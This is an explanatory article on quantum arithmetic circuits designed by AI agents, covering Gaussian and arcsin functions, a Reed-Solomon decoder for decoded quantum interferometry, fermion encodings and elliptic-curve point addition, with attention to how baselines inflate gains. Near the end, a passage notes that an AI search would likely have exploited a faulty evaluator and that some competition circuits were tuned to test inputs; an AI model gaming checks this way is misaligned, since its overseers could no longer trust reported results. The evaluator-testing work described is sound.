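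For x = 1.5, the circuit has to return e^(−2.25), which is about 0.1054. With eight fractional bits, it multiplies this by 256 to get 26.98 and rounds to 27, so the output register holds 27/256, or about 0.1055. The error is less than 0.0001.

The same rounding causes a larger relative error at larger x. At x = 2.4 the true value is about 0.0032, and the nearest value with eight fractional bits is 1/256, about 0.0039, which is 24% too high. Both outputs are acceptable if the task limits the absolute error. If it limits the percentage error instead, large x requires many more bits and therefore a larger circuit.

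The Gaussian is symmetric, so the circuit can ignore the sign of x and handle half as many inputs. With eight fractional bits, the output rounds to 0 for every input from 2.5 upward, so the circuit needs no polynomial there.

Exponentials also turn sums into products. For example, e^(−2.25) equals e^(−2) times e^(−0.25), or 0.1353 times 0.7788. Suppose a circuit has computed x² as a 16-bit number. It can look up the upper eight bits in one table of 256 entries and the lower eight in another, then multiply the two results, instead of using a single table of 65,536 entries. This saves more than 65,000 table entries but adds a multiplication, and the circuit must also compute and later clear x².

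The same limit on qubits applies to this circuit's 39-fold gain. The Gaussian gives the same output for x and −x, so replacing the input with the output would lose information. The circuit must therefore keep both in memory at the end, and a large gain would have to come mostly from the gates unless the earlier design used an unusual amount of working space.

### New designs and old baselines

Křelina reports that the gains in Claude's circuits across the eight tasks came more from new algorithmic structures than from tuning individual gates. Examples include using ancillas more efficiently, reconstructing intermediate results without storing the full history of the calculation, and replacing conditional arithmetic with swaps that move data into place.

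To illustrate the last of these, suppose a circuit must add A to a running total if a control bit is 1, and B if it is 0. Two controlled additions would take about 4n Toffolis, or 96 for 24-bit numbers. The circuit could instead swap A and B when the control bit is 0, add the contents of the first register, and swap them back. Each controlled swap takes n Toffolis and the plain addition takes n, for a total of 3n, or 72.

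Thomas Häner, Martin Roetteler and Krysta Svore's *Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic* (2018) is a plausible baseline for both tasks, since it includes circuits for Gaussians and arcsines. It also describes software that uses piecewise polynomials to generate circuits for smooth functions automatically. The software works for many functions, but a circuit designed for one function at one precision should be able to beat the circuits it generates.

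A separate study from Google DeepMind suggests by how much. In it, Kohli reports that agents based on the company's Gemini 4 model designed a circuit for arcsin, which also appears in the HHL rotation. The input has 25 bits and ranges from −1 to 1, and the error may be at most 0.000000125, or about 23 binary places. The baseline is Häner, Roetteler and Svore's piecewise-polynomial design, which Kohli calls the best-known published implementation for this setting.

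The agents first searched only among circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate quickly, much as Claude did. They then dropped this restriction and proved the result correct in Lean. The study scores a circuit by multiplying its number of T gates by its number of qubits, and lower is better.

| Arcsin circuit | T gates | Qubits | T gates × qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | – | – | more than 108,000,000 |
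| After the first search | 4,152 | 100 | 415,200 |
| After the second search | 3,698 | 100 | 369,800 |

The baseline's qubit count multiplied by its T-gate count is more than 290 times that of the final circuit, and the first search alone reduced this product by a factor of at least 260. Most of the reduction must come from using fewer T gates, because even if the baseline had used 500 qubits, five times as many as the new circuit, it would have needed at least 216,000 T gates, 58 times as many.

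Multiplying two 25-bit numbers in full with Gidney's controlled adder would take about 5,000 T gates, more than the entire new arcsin circuit. So the agents must have avoided full-width multiplication, for example by multiplying shorter numbers or relying more on tables. Kohli reports that the second search made the part of the circuit that looks up coefficients in a table 33% smaller, which reduced the total by 11%, so the lookup must have made up about a third of the circuit before that.

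Gu and colleagues searched only circuits that are easy to simulate, a restriction that could in principle rule out the best designs. For arcsin, lifting it in the second search saved only another 11%, little compared with the gain from the first search.

The factor of 290 isn't directly comparable with the 32 for Claude's HHL circuit, which computes arcsin(C/λ) rather than arcsin(y) and so involves a division. The two studies may also require different precision. If anything, DeepMind's comparison favors the baseline, whose error of about 0.000001 is eight times the limit for the new circuit. Counting T gates instead of Toffolis doesn't change the factor if a study converts both circuits at the same rate. But if the old circuit used seven T gates for each Toffoli, as in a standard older construction, and the new one used four, that alone would produce a factor of 1.75.

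Still, two different language models produced large improvements in the same kind of arithmetic, and in DeepMind's case the best published design was eight years old. This makes the 32-fold and 39-fold gains easier to believe, although a human expert who spent weeks on a single Gaussian circuit at a fixed precision might also have achieved part of the improvement.

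## The Reed-Solomon decoder used in quantum optimisation

Another of Claude's circuits is a decoder, which finds the errors in a string of numbers. Decoders normally repair damaged data. Reed-Solomon codes, which Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon introduced in 1960, protect compact discs and QR codes in this way. Claude's circuit is instead part of decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), a quantum algorithm for optimisation problems that creates errors on purpose and then has to find them. This decoding is unrelated to the error correction that keeps logical qubits reliable.

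Antipov reports that Claude replaced the earlier decoder's main method with one from the 1960s, and that after some further changes, the part of the decoder that had used the most gates needed about a twelfth as many.

### A polynomial that matches many lists

DQI can look for a polynomial whose values appear on as many lists as possible. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7, so 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 5. Each number y from 1 to 6 has a list of three acceptable values, and the candidates are the polynomials a + by + cy². The table shows the results for one candidate, y² + 1.

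| y | Acceptable values | y² + 1 modulo 7 | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 5, 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0, 3, 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Yes |

This polynomial matches five of the six lists, while a random one matches 2.6 on average. A laptop could try all 343 candidates. At Google Quantum AI, Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025) analysed a far larger instance in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*. That instance has 4,095 lists, and the polynomial has 70 coefficients with 4,096 possible values each, so the number of candidates has 253 digits. They estimate that the best classical attacks they know would need more than 10^23 trials to match DQI's result, though someone could still discover a better attack. An ordinary computer can easily check a proposed polynomial by counting its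 matches.

### Why the algorithm needs a decoder

A quantum computer can put all the polynomials into an equal superposition, but measuring that superposition would return one at random. DQI instead prepares a superposition in which polynomials with more matches have larger amplitudes. It does this in four steps.

1. The circuit prepares a superposition of error patterns. A pattern has one number for each list, and nearly all of these numbers are 0. The amplitudes of the patterns encode which values are acceptable.
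2. For each pattern, the circuit computes a short series of check sums, called the syndrome, in a second register.
3. The circuit clears the register that holds the error pattern.
4. A quantum Fourier transform turns the superposition of syndromes into the desired superposition of polynomials.

The decoder does the third step. Error patterns left in memory would spoil the interference in the fourth step, as an uncleared ancilla does. Running the first two steps backwards would clear the patterns, but also the syndromes. The circuit therefore has to compute each error pattern from its syndrome alone and subtract it from the register. Since the syndromes are in superposition, one fixed sequence of gates must do this for all of them.

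This is possible only if no two error patterns share a syndrome. For the 70-coefficient problem, any two valid strings of the Reed-Solomon code differ in at least 71 places. If two different patterns with at most 35 errors each had the same syndrome, their difference would be a valid string with at most 70 nonzero numbers, which is impossible. So a decoder can identify up to 35 errors unambiguously. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (2026) uses the same property in a related problem, keeping the number of errors below half the code's minimum distance so that a standard Reed-Solomon decoder can run in superposition.

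Correcting more errors leads to better solutions. Suppose half of all values are acceptable, so that a random polynomial matches half the lists. By Khattar, Shutty and colleagues' formula for large problems, a decoder that can handle errors in 1% of positions raises the expected share of matches to about 60%. With 5% the share is about 72%, and with 10% it is 80%. In their instance, the decoder handles 35 errors in 4,095 positions, a little under 1%, and each list contains 2,016 of the 4,096 values. The formula gives about 58% for DQI, compared with 49% for a random polynomial.

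### Reading the errors from a sequence

In the small example, the first check sum is the sum of the errors, the second is the sum of each error times its position, and the third is the sum of each error times the square of its position. For a single error of 3 at position 2, the sums are 3, 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × 4 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7.

The decoder receives only the sequence 3, 6, 5. Each term is twice the previous one modulo 7 (2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7), so the error must be at position 2. The first term, 3, is the size of the error.

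With a second error, of 1 at position 4, and a fourth check sum, the sequence becomes 4, 3, 0, 4. No single multiplier generates this sequence, but from the third term on, each term is 6 times the sum of the previous two, modulo 7. The third term is 6 × (4 + 3) = 42, which reduces to 0, and the fourth is 6 × (3 + 0) = 18, which reduces to 4.

To recover the positions, the decoder writes the rule as an equation, x² = 6x + 6. Its solutions modulo 7 are 2 and 4, which are the error positions. The decoder then finds the sizes of the errors from the check sums by solving two linear equations. In general, k errors produce a sequence whose rule uses k earlier terms, and the decoder needs 2k check sums to find that rule. Most of the work in decoding is finding the shortest rule that generates the whole sequence.

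### Two methods for finding the rule

Antipov writes that the earlier circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers by dividing one by the other, then dividing the divisor by the remainder, and so on. The same method works for polynomials. For four check sums, it starts by dividing x⁴ by a polynomial whose coefficients are the check sums, and it stops when the remainder has no terms in x² or higher. The extended version also combines the quotients along the way, which gives the rule.

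The sequence 4, 3, 0, 4 takes two divisions, which leave remainders with highest powers x² and then x⁰. The single error at position 2 gives the sequence 3, 6, 5, 3, which takes only one division and leaves a remainder with highest power x⁰. An ordinary program divides until it has finished, but a quantum circuit may hold both sequences in the same superposition, so at any given gate one may be halfway through a division that the other has already completed.

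Khattar, Shutty and colleagues deal with this by using a synchronised version of the algorithm and working out a limit on its number of iterations. They also make it compact, with a leading memory term of 2nb qubits, where n is the number of check sums and b is the number of bits in each. With 70 check sums of 12 bits, that is 1,680 of the 1,885 qubits they need for all of DQI.

Claude used the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, which reads the sequence one term at a time. It predicts each term from its current rule and corrects the rule if the prediction is wrong. For the sequence 4, 3, 0, 4, it runs as follows.

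| Round | Prediction | Actual term | Rule after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 × the previous term |
| 2 | 4 × 4 = 2 | 3 | 6 × the previous term |
| 3 | 6 × 3 = 4 | 0 | 6 × the sum of the previous two |
| 4 | 6 × (0 + 3) = 4 | 4 | No change |

To correct a rule, the algorithm adds the multiple of an earlier failed rule that makes the two mismatches cancel. Every round consists of a prediction, a comparison and an adjustment, and four terms always take four rounds. The sequence 3, 6, 5, 3 therefore takes four, even though the algorithm has found its rule by the end of the second. The extra rounds waste some computation on an ordinary computer, but a quantum circuit has to include the gates for the longest case anyway.

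Some decisions still depend on the data. For example, the rule had to become longer in round 3, while a new multiplier was enough in round 2. The circuit must implement these decisions with controlled operations and be able to recover each old rule when it runs backwards.

The paper that introduced DQI, *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024), already includes a reversible version of Berlekamp-Massey and identifies the search for the shortest rule as the most resource-intensive step in decoding. It also notes that directly translating the usual program would add a lot of overhead, because that program branches and overwrites variables. The choice of algorithm alone therefore can't account for Claude's result, and the further changes that Antipov mentions must have contributed.

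### Where the 12-fold gain applies

According to press reports on the study, the new circuit reduces the Toffoli count from about 5.1 million to about 440,000, a factor of 11.6, and uses slightly fewer qubits. The combined gain is about 12, almost all of it from the lower Toffoli count.

The baseline is very probably the circuit by Khattar, Shutty and colleagues. It was designed for DQI and, like the earlier circuit Antipov describes, uses the extended Euclidean algorithm. The sizes also fit, because their whole algorithm takes 5.72 million Toffolis per run. The baseline's 5.1 million is 89% of that, a plausible share for the step that dominates the total.

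Antipov says the 12-fold reduction applies to the most expensive part of the decoder, presumably the search for the rule. A complete decoder must also find the positions and sizes of the errors. If those stages took another 300,000 Toffolis in each design (an invented figure), the total would fall from 5.4 million to 740,000, a factor of 7.3 instead of 11.6.

A rough count shows that 440,000 Toffolis is reasonable for this algorithm. Khattar, Shutty and colleagues use a binary field, a number system whose elements are strings of bits, here 12 bits long. Adding two elements is an exclusive-or, which needs no Toffolis. Multiplying them by long multiplication needs 12 × 12 = 144 Toffolis. In round k, the rule typically has about k/2 terms, so making a prediction and adjusting the rule together take about k multiplications. Over 70 rounds that is roughly 2,500 multiplications, or 360,000 Toffolis.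 A real circuit also needs divisions and controlled steps, but it can use multiplication methods that need fewer than 144 Toffolis.

If Claude's task had the same dimensions, its circuit would use close to the number of gates the arithmetic requires. Euclid's algorithm needs roughly the same amount of arithmetic, which suggests that many of the 5.1 million gates were used to synchronise the computation across different inputs and to save qubits. The earlier designers had good reason to save qubits, since memory was one of their main concerns, but the extra gates worsen their score when gates are multiplied by qubits.

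### Saving memory with a failure budget

Claude also tried to reduce the memory the circuit reserves for unusual inputs. Antipov reports that Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that the circuit almost always needs to store at most one exceptional intermediate value. The circuit reserves 19 qubits for this value, whereas a design that handled the worst case would need hundreds. About one run in 10,000 produces more exceptions than the circuit can store and ends in an error, which is within the task's allowed failure rate.

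Antipov doesn't name the task in that passage, but the passage comes directly after the account of the decoder, and its numbers are consistent with the decoder. Suppose an exception occurs when some value in a round is 0. In a field of 4,096 elements, a value that behaves randomly is 0 about once in 4,096 times. Over 70 rounds, the chances would be as follows.

| Exceptions in a run | Share of runs |
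|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| One | 1.7% |
| Two or more | 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000 |

Storing one exceptional value would take 12 qubits, and recording the round in which it occurred would take another 7, or 19 in total. Reserving 12 qubits for every round would take 840. That the circuit stores only one exceptional value is only a guess, but it gives exactly the reported 19 qubits and comes close to the reported failure rate.

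The simulations measured that rate precisely. At one failure in 10,000, 403 million runs contain about 40,000 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1% of its value. A sample of 100,000 runs would contain only about 10 failures, and the estimate could easily be off by half. However, DQI also creates patterns with fewer than the maximum number of errors, and simulating only patterns with the maximum would give little information about how often the others fail.

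DQI can tolerate occasional decoder failures fairly well. It uses the decoder once per run, so errors don't build up. By the square-root bound from the Google study, a failure rate of 0.01% changes the probability of any measurement result by at most 2 percentage points. The user can also count the final polynomial's matches and run the algorithm again if there are too few.

The failure budget complicates the comparison with the earlier circuit. It mainly saves memory here, so it can't explain much of the fall in Toffoli gates. But it saves hundreds of qubits, and the new circuit uses only slightly fewer than the old one. Without the budget, Claude's circuit might well need more qubits than the earlier circuit.

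Suppose the earlier circuit uses 1,900 qubits and Claude's uses 1,850, and that covering the worst case would add 400 to Claude's (all invented figures). Claude's circuit would then need 2,250 qubits, and its combined gain would fall from 11.9 to 9.8. That would still be a large improvement, but Claude's circuit would use fewer gates and more qubits than the earlier one, instead of fewer of both. A stricter comparison would allow the Euclidean circuit the same failure rate and remove any memory and iterations it keeps for rare inputs.

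## The other four tasks in which both counts fell

Four more of Claude's circuits beat their baselines on both Toffoli count and peak qubits, but the published summaries of the study contain little about them. Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that the eight tasks come from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory, but they don't name the tasks there. 林's article doesn't name these four either, and neither source gives their problem sizes, baselines, separate gate and qubit counts or failure budgets, or explains how Claude changed the designs. According to 林, the project's public repository, uncompute, includes a record of the results.

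Of the four tasks already described, the Reed-Solomon decoder belongs to optimisation and point addition to number theory, while the HHL rotation and the Gaussian are both numerical functions, one of them used in chemistry. Since there are five fields, at least one must be represented only among the remaining four tasks, most likely quantum simulation or chemistry.

Křelina reports gains ranging from about 4-fold to more than 9,100-fold across the whole study. The HHL rotation, the Gaussian and the decoder improved by factors of 32, 39 and 12, and point addition has no overall factor. The 9,100-fold gain must therefore belong to one of the other four tasks, and the 4-fold gain probably does too. Neither factor shows whether the savings came mainly from gates or from qubits.

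### A 9,100-fold gain without a published design

The Gaussian's 39-fold gain is reportedly the largest for any task with a published design, so the task with the 9,100-fold gain had none. The researchers must have compared Claude's circuit for that task with something else, such as one they assembled themselves from standard parts.

This makes the figure much weaker evidence than the 39. A published design is usually the work of specialists who were trying to save gates or qubits, while researchers who build a baseline only for a comparison have less reason to spend weeks improving it.

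The earlier estimates for a 24-bit Gaussian show how much this can matter. The design with quadratic polynomials needs about 23,800 times fewer Toffolis than a table of every value, but only 3.3 times fewer than the design with straight lines. Piecewise polynomials are a standard method, so a designer could get the 23,800-fold reduction without any new idea.

The abstract describes all seven double reductions as improvements on the state of the art. For a task with no published circuit, "state of the art" can only mean the best circuit available at the time. A 9,100-fold gain shows that the baseline was very far from the best possible circuit, but not how close Claude's circuit is to the best possible one. A better test would be to give the same specification to a human specialist or another AI system and compare the results.

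### One result against three baselines

A separate study from the same month can be used to measure how much a baseline matters in a quantum simulation problem. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) gave three problems to AI agents built on Claude models. These problems differ from the eight in Gu and colleagues' study because Crichigno and Flammia counted operations other than Toffolis.

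One of the problems is how to represent electrons on qubits. When two electrons trade places, the amplitude changes sign. Qubits don't behave this way, so the encoding has to account for the sign. The Jordan-Wigner encoding, a standard choice, numbers the sites where an electron can be and gives each one a qubit. If an electron hops from site 1 to site 4, the sign depends on how many electrons are at sites 2 and 3, so the hop involves all four qubits.

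The score is the total Pauli weight, which adds up the number of qubits that each term in the description of the system acts on. A 3 × 3 grid with its sites numbered row by row has six horizontal hops and six vertical hops. Each hop has four terms, and each term acts on two qubits if the hop is horizontal and four if it is vertical, so the hops contribute 4 × (6 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 144. Each of the 12 adjacent pairs also has an interaction made up of two one-qubit terms and one two-qubit term, which adds 12 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 48. The nine single-site terms add one each, bringing the total to 201.

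The same calculation for a 15 × 15 grid gives a total weight of 17,025, mostly because each vertical hop now involves 16 qubits. The agents found an encoding with a total of 10,749. How large an improvement this is depends on what it is compared with.

| Baseline for the 15 × 15 grid | Total weight | Reduction by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan-Wigner encoding, numbered by rows | 17,025 | 37% |
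| Best value published for an existing optimiser | – | 23% |
| Ternary-tree encoding in snake order | 12,020 | 11% |

The ternary tree arranges the qubits in a branching structure so that most terms involve fewer qubits. In snake order, the numbering runs left to right along one row and right to left along the next. This encoding combines known ideas but beats the published value for the optimiser. If Crichigno and Flammia had compared their result only with the Jordan-Wigner encoding, the gain would look more than three times as large as it does against the best standard design.

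The record came from six programs, each of which added one idea to the code before it. The starting point was a tree whose branches follow the geometry of the grid, so that adjacent sites share many qubits and much of the weight cancels when an electron hops between them. The most important later change was a way to alter an encoding while keeping it valid.

An encoding gives each site two strings of Pauli operators. X flips a qubit, Z reverses the sign if the qubit is 1, and Y does both, up to a constant factor. The encoding is valid if every pair of strings anticommutes, meaning that applying the two in the opposite order reverses the sign. For two sites, the Jordan-Wigner strings are X₁ and Y₁ for site 1, and Z₁X₂ and Z₁Y₂ for site 2, where the subscripts indicate the qubit.

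The agents' method picks some other string and multiplies it into every string that anticommutes with it. With Z₁Z₂, the strings for site 1 become Y₁Z₂ and X₁Z₂, and those for site 2 become Y₂ and X₂ (again up to constant factors). All four still anticommute with each other, but site 1 now has the longer strings. Every step gives another valid encoding, so on a large grid a program can use many steps to shorten the terms that contribute most to the total.

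### Mistakes in baselines and evaluators

Researchers can also make mistakes in baselines they build themselves. Crichigno and Flammia tried to reproduce a table of published encoding results before they started the agents, and in doing so found two mistakes in their evaluator. It had left out two of the three terms in each interaction and the imaginary parts of the hops.

After they corrected these, the evaluator matched the published maximum weights for Jordan-Wigner encodings on grids up to 8 × 8, but not the published totals. The published total for the 3 × 3 grid was 237, but a search through all 362,880 ways of numbering the nine sites confirmed that the minimum is 201. An agent could have beaten the published figure by 15% just by numbering the sites row by row.

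Their second problem concerns quantum computers in which only adjacent qubits can interact. If four qubits a, b, c and d lie in a line, the machine needs two SWAP operations to bring a and d next to each other. A standard swap network brings every pair together in turn, including pairs that don't need to interact. On an 8 × 8 grid, the agents' layouts needed 73% fewer SWAPs than this network. Some of that reduction was easy to get, because Crichigno and Flammia had found before the competition that a simple greedy rule, which picks the move that looks best at each step, beat the network on every instance they tested. The best programs improved on the greedy rule by evaluating each SWAP by its effect 30 to 40 steps later.

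The third problem is to apply phases that depend on combinations of bits, using as few controlled-NOTs as possible. Suppose a circuit must apply one phase if a ⊕ b is 1, another if b ⊕ c is 1, and a third if a ⊕ b ⊕ c is 1, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. Computing and clearing each combination separately takes 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 controlled-NOTs. A circuit that moves directly from one combination to the next needs only five.

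| Step | Qubit b holds | Qubit c holds | Phase applied for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a to b | a ⊕ b | c | a ⊕ b |
| Add b to c | a ⊕ b | a ⊕ b ⊕ c | a ⊕ b ⊕ c |
| Add a to b | b | a ⊕ b ⊕ c | – |
| Add a to c | b | b ⊕ c | b ⊕ c |
| Add b to c | b | c | – |

The agents' best program uses the same principle on a larger scale, with a single route through all the combinations. Its eight-qubit circuits use up to 66% fewer controlled-NOTs than those from standard synthesis, and its circuits are optimal at every size up to four qubits.

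Here too, the first version of the evaluator had a serious fault. It compared the phases but not the final values of the qubits, so it would have accepted a circuit that used half the proper number of gates because it never cleared its combinations. Crichigno and Flammia found this by submitting deliberately broken circuits. An AI search would probably have found it too, since exploiting the fault was an easy way to improve the score by a large amount.

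Gu and colleagues' evaluator checks the outputs, the phases and the ancillas, so it would catch this mistake. Crichigno and Flammia raise two other objections that bear on its design. They argue that a combined score can lead a search to worsen one count to improve another, so they report each count separately. Such a trade can't have caused the gains in the four tasks here, because both counts fell in all of them.

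They also object to random testing. They report that in the public competition on elliptic-curve circuits, some approximate circuits were tuned to the test inputs. Their own evaluators use exact checks that cover every case. Such checks aren't always possible for large arithmetic circuits, but a circuit selected by a search can at least be tested on fresh random inputs.

### Electrical forces between particles

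Khattar and colleagues describe three benchmarks that are closer to Claude's tasks because they also use circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate one input at a time. One is the Reed-Solomon decoder. The other two are examples of subroutines from simulation and chemistry, though they may not match any of the four unnamed tasks.

One of these tasks is to compute 1/√x, which is the slowest part of some simulations of charged particles. Khattar and colleagues give modelling fusion reactors as an application. These simulations store the position of every particle on a three-dimensional grid. The electrical energy between two particles is inversely proportional to the distance between them, so the circuit subtracts their coordinates, squares the three differences, adds the squares to get x, and computes 1/√x.

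For example, if two particles are 1, 2 and 2 grid steps apart in the three directions, then x = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and the answer is 1/3. A simple simulation of 100 particles would do this calculation for each of the 4,950 pairs at every time step, so even a small saving in the subroutine adds up.

Like the HHL angle, this function is very steep for small inputs. With 10-bit coordinates, x can reach about 3.1 million, and a single set of polynomial pieces covering that range would need very narrow pieces near 0.

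A designer can shrink the range of x first. Dividing x by 4 doubles 1/√x, and dividing a binary number by 4 only shifts it by two places. For example, 9 is 1001 in binary, and shifting it by two places gives 10.01, or 2.25. The circuit computes 1/√2.25 = 0.667 and halves it to get 1/√9 = 0.333. Enough such shifts bring every nonzero x between 1 and 4, so the polynomials need to cover only that interval.

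Khattar and colleagues' reference circuit uses cubic polynomials and rescales them to cover the numbers from 2 to 4. This works because 1/√(2w) is 0.707 times 1/√w. For an input of 2.25, w is 1.125, so the circuit would compute 1/√1.125 = 0.943 and multiply that by 0.707 to get 0.667 again.

The size of the shift depends on x, which may be in superposition, so the circuit needs controlled swaps. For a 22-bit x there are 11 possible shifts, from 0 to 20 places. Four layers of controlled swaps are enough to select any of them, using at most 88 Toffolis. A single 24-bit multiplication takes about 1,152, so letting the binary point move is worthwhile in this case.

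#### Returning a phase instead of a number

The simulation needs the value of 1/√x only temporarily, to apply a phase. This phase is the angle through which the amplitude of each arrangement of particles turns, and it equals the arrangement's energy multiplied by the elapsed time, in suitable units. The sign changes in earlier examples are half turns. If the energy is 1/3 and the time is 1.5, the angle is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Once the circuit has applied the phase, it can clear every number it has computed.

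This affects how much memory a better design can save. A Gaussian circuit must hold both x and e^(−x²) when it finishes, but a circuit that returns only a phase ends with only the particles' coordinates in memory. Its differences, squares, x and intermediate polynomial results are all temporary, so a designer has more freedom to clear them early or compute them in a different order.

A phase is also harder to check than a sign. Khattar and colleagues' simulator stores an angle to 128 bits of precision for each test input and accepts the circuit's result only if it is within a set tolerance of the correct one.

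Randomly placed particles would make poor test inputs because they are rarely close together, and the energy is largest and changes fastest at short distances. On a grid with 1,024 points in each direction, two randomly placed particles are within 10 steps of each other only about 4 times in a million, so a test with 100,000 random inputs would usually contain no such pair. A real simulation may have many. Khattar and colleagues therefore specify the distribution of test inputs for each benchmark.

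They also handle failures differently than a fixed failure budget does. In some of their benchmarks the circuit must pass every test, and in others the score includes the extra runs needed because of failures. For example, if 10% of runs fail and the user can detect and repeat them, the average number of runs is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which is 11% more than if none failed. A designer would then leave out the gates for rare inputs only if this saved more than the repeats added. With a fixed budget, a search can use the whole allowance without worsening its score.

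### Loading and applying rotation angles

The remaining benchmark comes from a different way of simulating molecules, in which qubits record which orbitals are occupied instead of the position of each electron. An orbital is one of the states an electron in a molecule can have. The molecule's energy is easier to describe if the algorithm can switch between several sets of orbitals, each set made by mixing the original orbitals.

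The switch consists of Givens rotations, each of which mixes two orbitals by a chosen angle. Three rotations can turn the first of four orbitals into an equal mixture of all four.

| Rotation | Angle | Weights of the four orbitals afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Orbitals 1 and 2 | 60° | 0.5, 0.866, 0, 0 |
| Orbitals 2 and 3 | 54.7° | 0.5, 0.5, 0.707, 0 |
| Orbitals 3 and 4 | 45° | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

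Another mixture needs the same three rotations with different angles. The algorithm holds the desired mixture's index in superposition, uses QROM to load the matching angles, applies the rotations and then clears the angles. According to Khattar and colleagues, the lookups and the controlled rotations use most of the resources in the best algorithms of this type.

A designer has to decide how many angles to load at once. Suppose a molecule has 100 orbitals, so that each mixture needs 99 angles, and that the table contains 1,000 mixtures. Each angle has 16 bits and takes 32 Toffolis to apply, and the rest of the circuit occupies 200 qubits. (These numbers are invented, and the counts leave out the cost of clearing the angles.)

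| Angles loaded at once | Lookups | Toffolis | Qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 4,168 | 1,784 | 7.4 million |
| 20 | 5 | 8,168 | 520 | 4.2 million |
| 1 | 99 | 102,168 | 216 | 22.1 million |

Of these three plans, loading 20 angles at a time gives the best score, because a lookup takes 1,000 Toffolis however many angles it loads, while each angle in memory occupies 16 qubits. A search that can change only the number of angles loaded at a time could improve the score a lot, but it would always lower one count by raising the other. Reducing both, as Claude did in its four tasks, requires some other change to the design.

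One way is to store less precise angles. With 12 bits per angle and 24 Toffolis to apply each one, the plan that loads 20 angles at a time would need 7,376 Toffolis and 440 qubits, and the product of the two would fall to 3.2 million. But the spacing between available angles would grow from about 0.005 degrees to 0.09. This would be a real improvement only if the task allowed the larger error and the baseline could use 12-bit angles too.

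A design can also look better by moving work to a part of the algorithm that the evaluator doesn't count. For example, a different description of the molecule might need a smaller table of angles but a more complicated starting state. Khattar and colleagues can't check the preparation of that state with their simulator, so they use formulas to estimate the resources it needs and add the estimate to the score. A smaller table then improves the score only if it saves more than the change adds elsewhere.

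## Elliptic-curve point addition, the task without an outright win

The eighth task is to add two points on an elliptic curve, which a quantum computer would have to do repeatedly to break a common type of cryptographic key. Claude's circuit has neither the lowest Toffoli count nor the lowest qubit count of any published design. It uses far fewer gates than an earlier circuit with very few qubits, and far fewer qubits than another with a low gate count, so the size of the improvement depends on which one it is compared with.

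### Adding points on a curve

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2. Cryptographers do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, but this example uses 7. The point (0, 4) is on the curve because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and 0³ + 2 is also 2. The point (3, 6) is on the curve too.

Adding two points means drawing the line through them, finding the third place where it meets the curve, and reversing the sign of y there. From (0, 4) to (3, 6), y rises by 2 while x rises by 3, so the slope is 2 divided by 3. Modulo 7, dividing by 3 means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 3. Since 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, the inverse is 5, and the slope is 2 × 5 = 10, or 3 modulo 7. The line meets the curve again at (6, 1). Reversing the sign of y gives (6, −1), which is (6, 6) modulo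 7.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a whole number k, and the matching public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed starting point. Computing the public key from k is quick, because repeated doubling reaches 16 copies in four additions and 1,024 copies in ten. Recovering k from the public key is much harder. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that the best general methods for ordinary computers need a number of additions that grows with the square root of the prime. For a 256-bit prime, that is on the order of 10^38 additions.

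Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would find k efficiently on a large enough error-corrected quantum computer. It adds points in superposition and uses interference to extract k. Nearly all of its gates are in the point additions. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes a version that performs a few dozen of these additions.

### Where the gates and qubits go

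Most of a point addition consists of additions and multiplications modulo the prime, but computing the slope also requires a division, which involves modular inversion. Antipov reports that this inversion takes the most resources, and Luo and colleagues identify it as the main reason the circuit needs so much memory.

Gidney gives a slightly different answer in a blog post, naming in-place modular multiplication as the step that needs the most resources. This replaces y with x × y and keeps x. The two answers largely agree, because in-place multiplication includes a division. If x = 3 and y = 4, the product modulo 7 is 5. To clear the old value of y, the circuit must be able to recover 4 from 3 and 5, which means dividing 5 by 3 modulo 7. Schrottenloher notes that a point addition needs this operation twice, and that earlier designs built it from a multiplication and an inversion, of which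 the inversion took more gates.

The usual way to find the inverse of a large number is Euclid's algorithm, which also appeared in the earlier Reed-Solomon decoder. Its steps depend on the input, so designers often store a record of which steps it took to keep the circuit reversible. In the most compact form that Schrottenloher considers, this record takes at least 2.12 qubits per bit of the prime, or about 540 qubits for a 256-bit prime.

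### Recovering past choices

Claude started from a different classical method, divsteps, which Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published in 2019. The software library libsecp256k1, written for the curve that Bitcoin uses, bases its modular inversion on their paper, according to its documentation. Divsteps repeats a simple step a fixed number of times, because Bernstein and Yang wanted the calculation to take the same time for every input. If the time varied, an attacker who measured it might learn something about the secret numbers in the program.

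A quantum circuit also needs a fixed sequence of steps. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) point out this similarity between reversible circuits and software that resists timing attacks. But a fixed number of steps is not enough. Each step of divsteps still chooses between different updates, and an ordinary program discards the record of that choice, which a reversible circuit cannot simply do. Gu and colleagues write that this classical algorithm had been impractical for reversible integer arithmetic.

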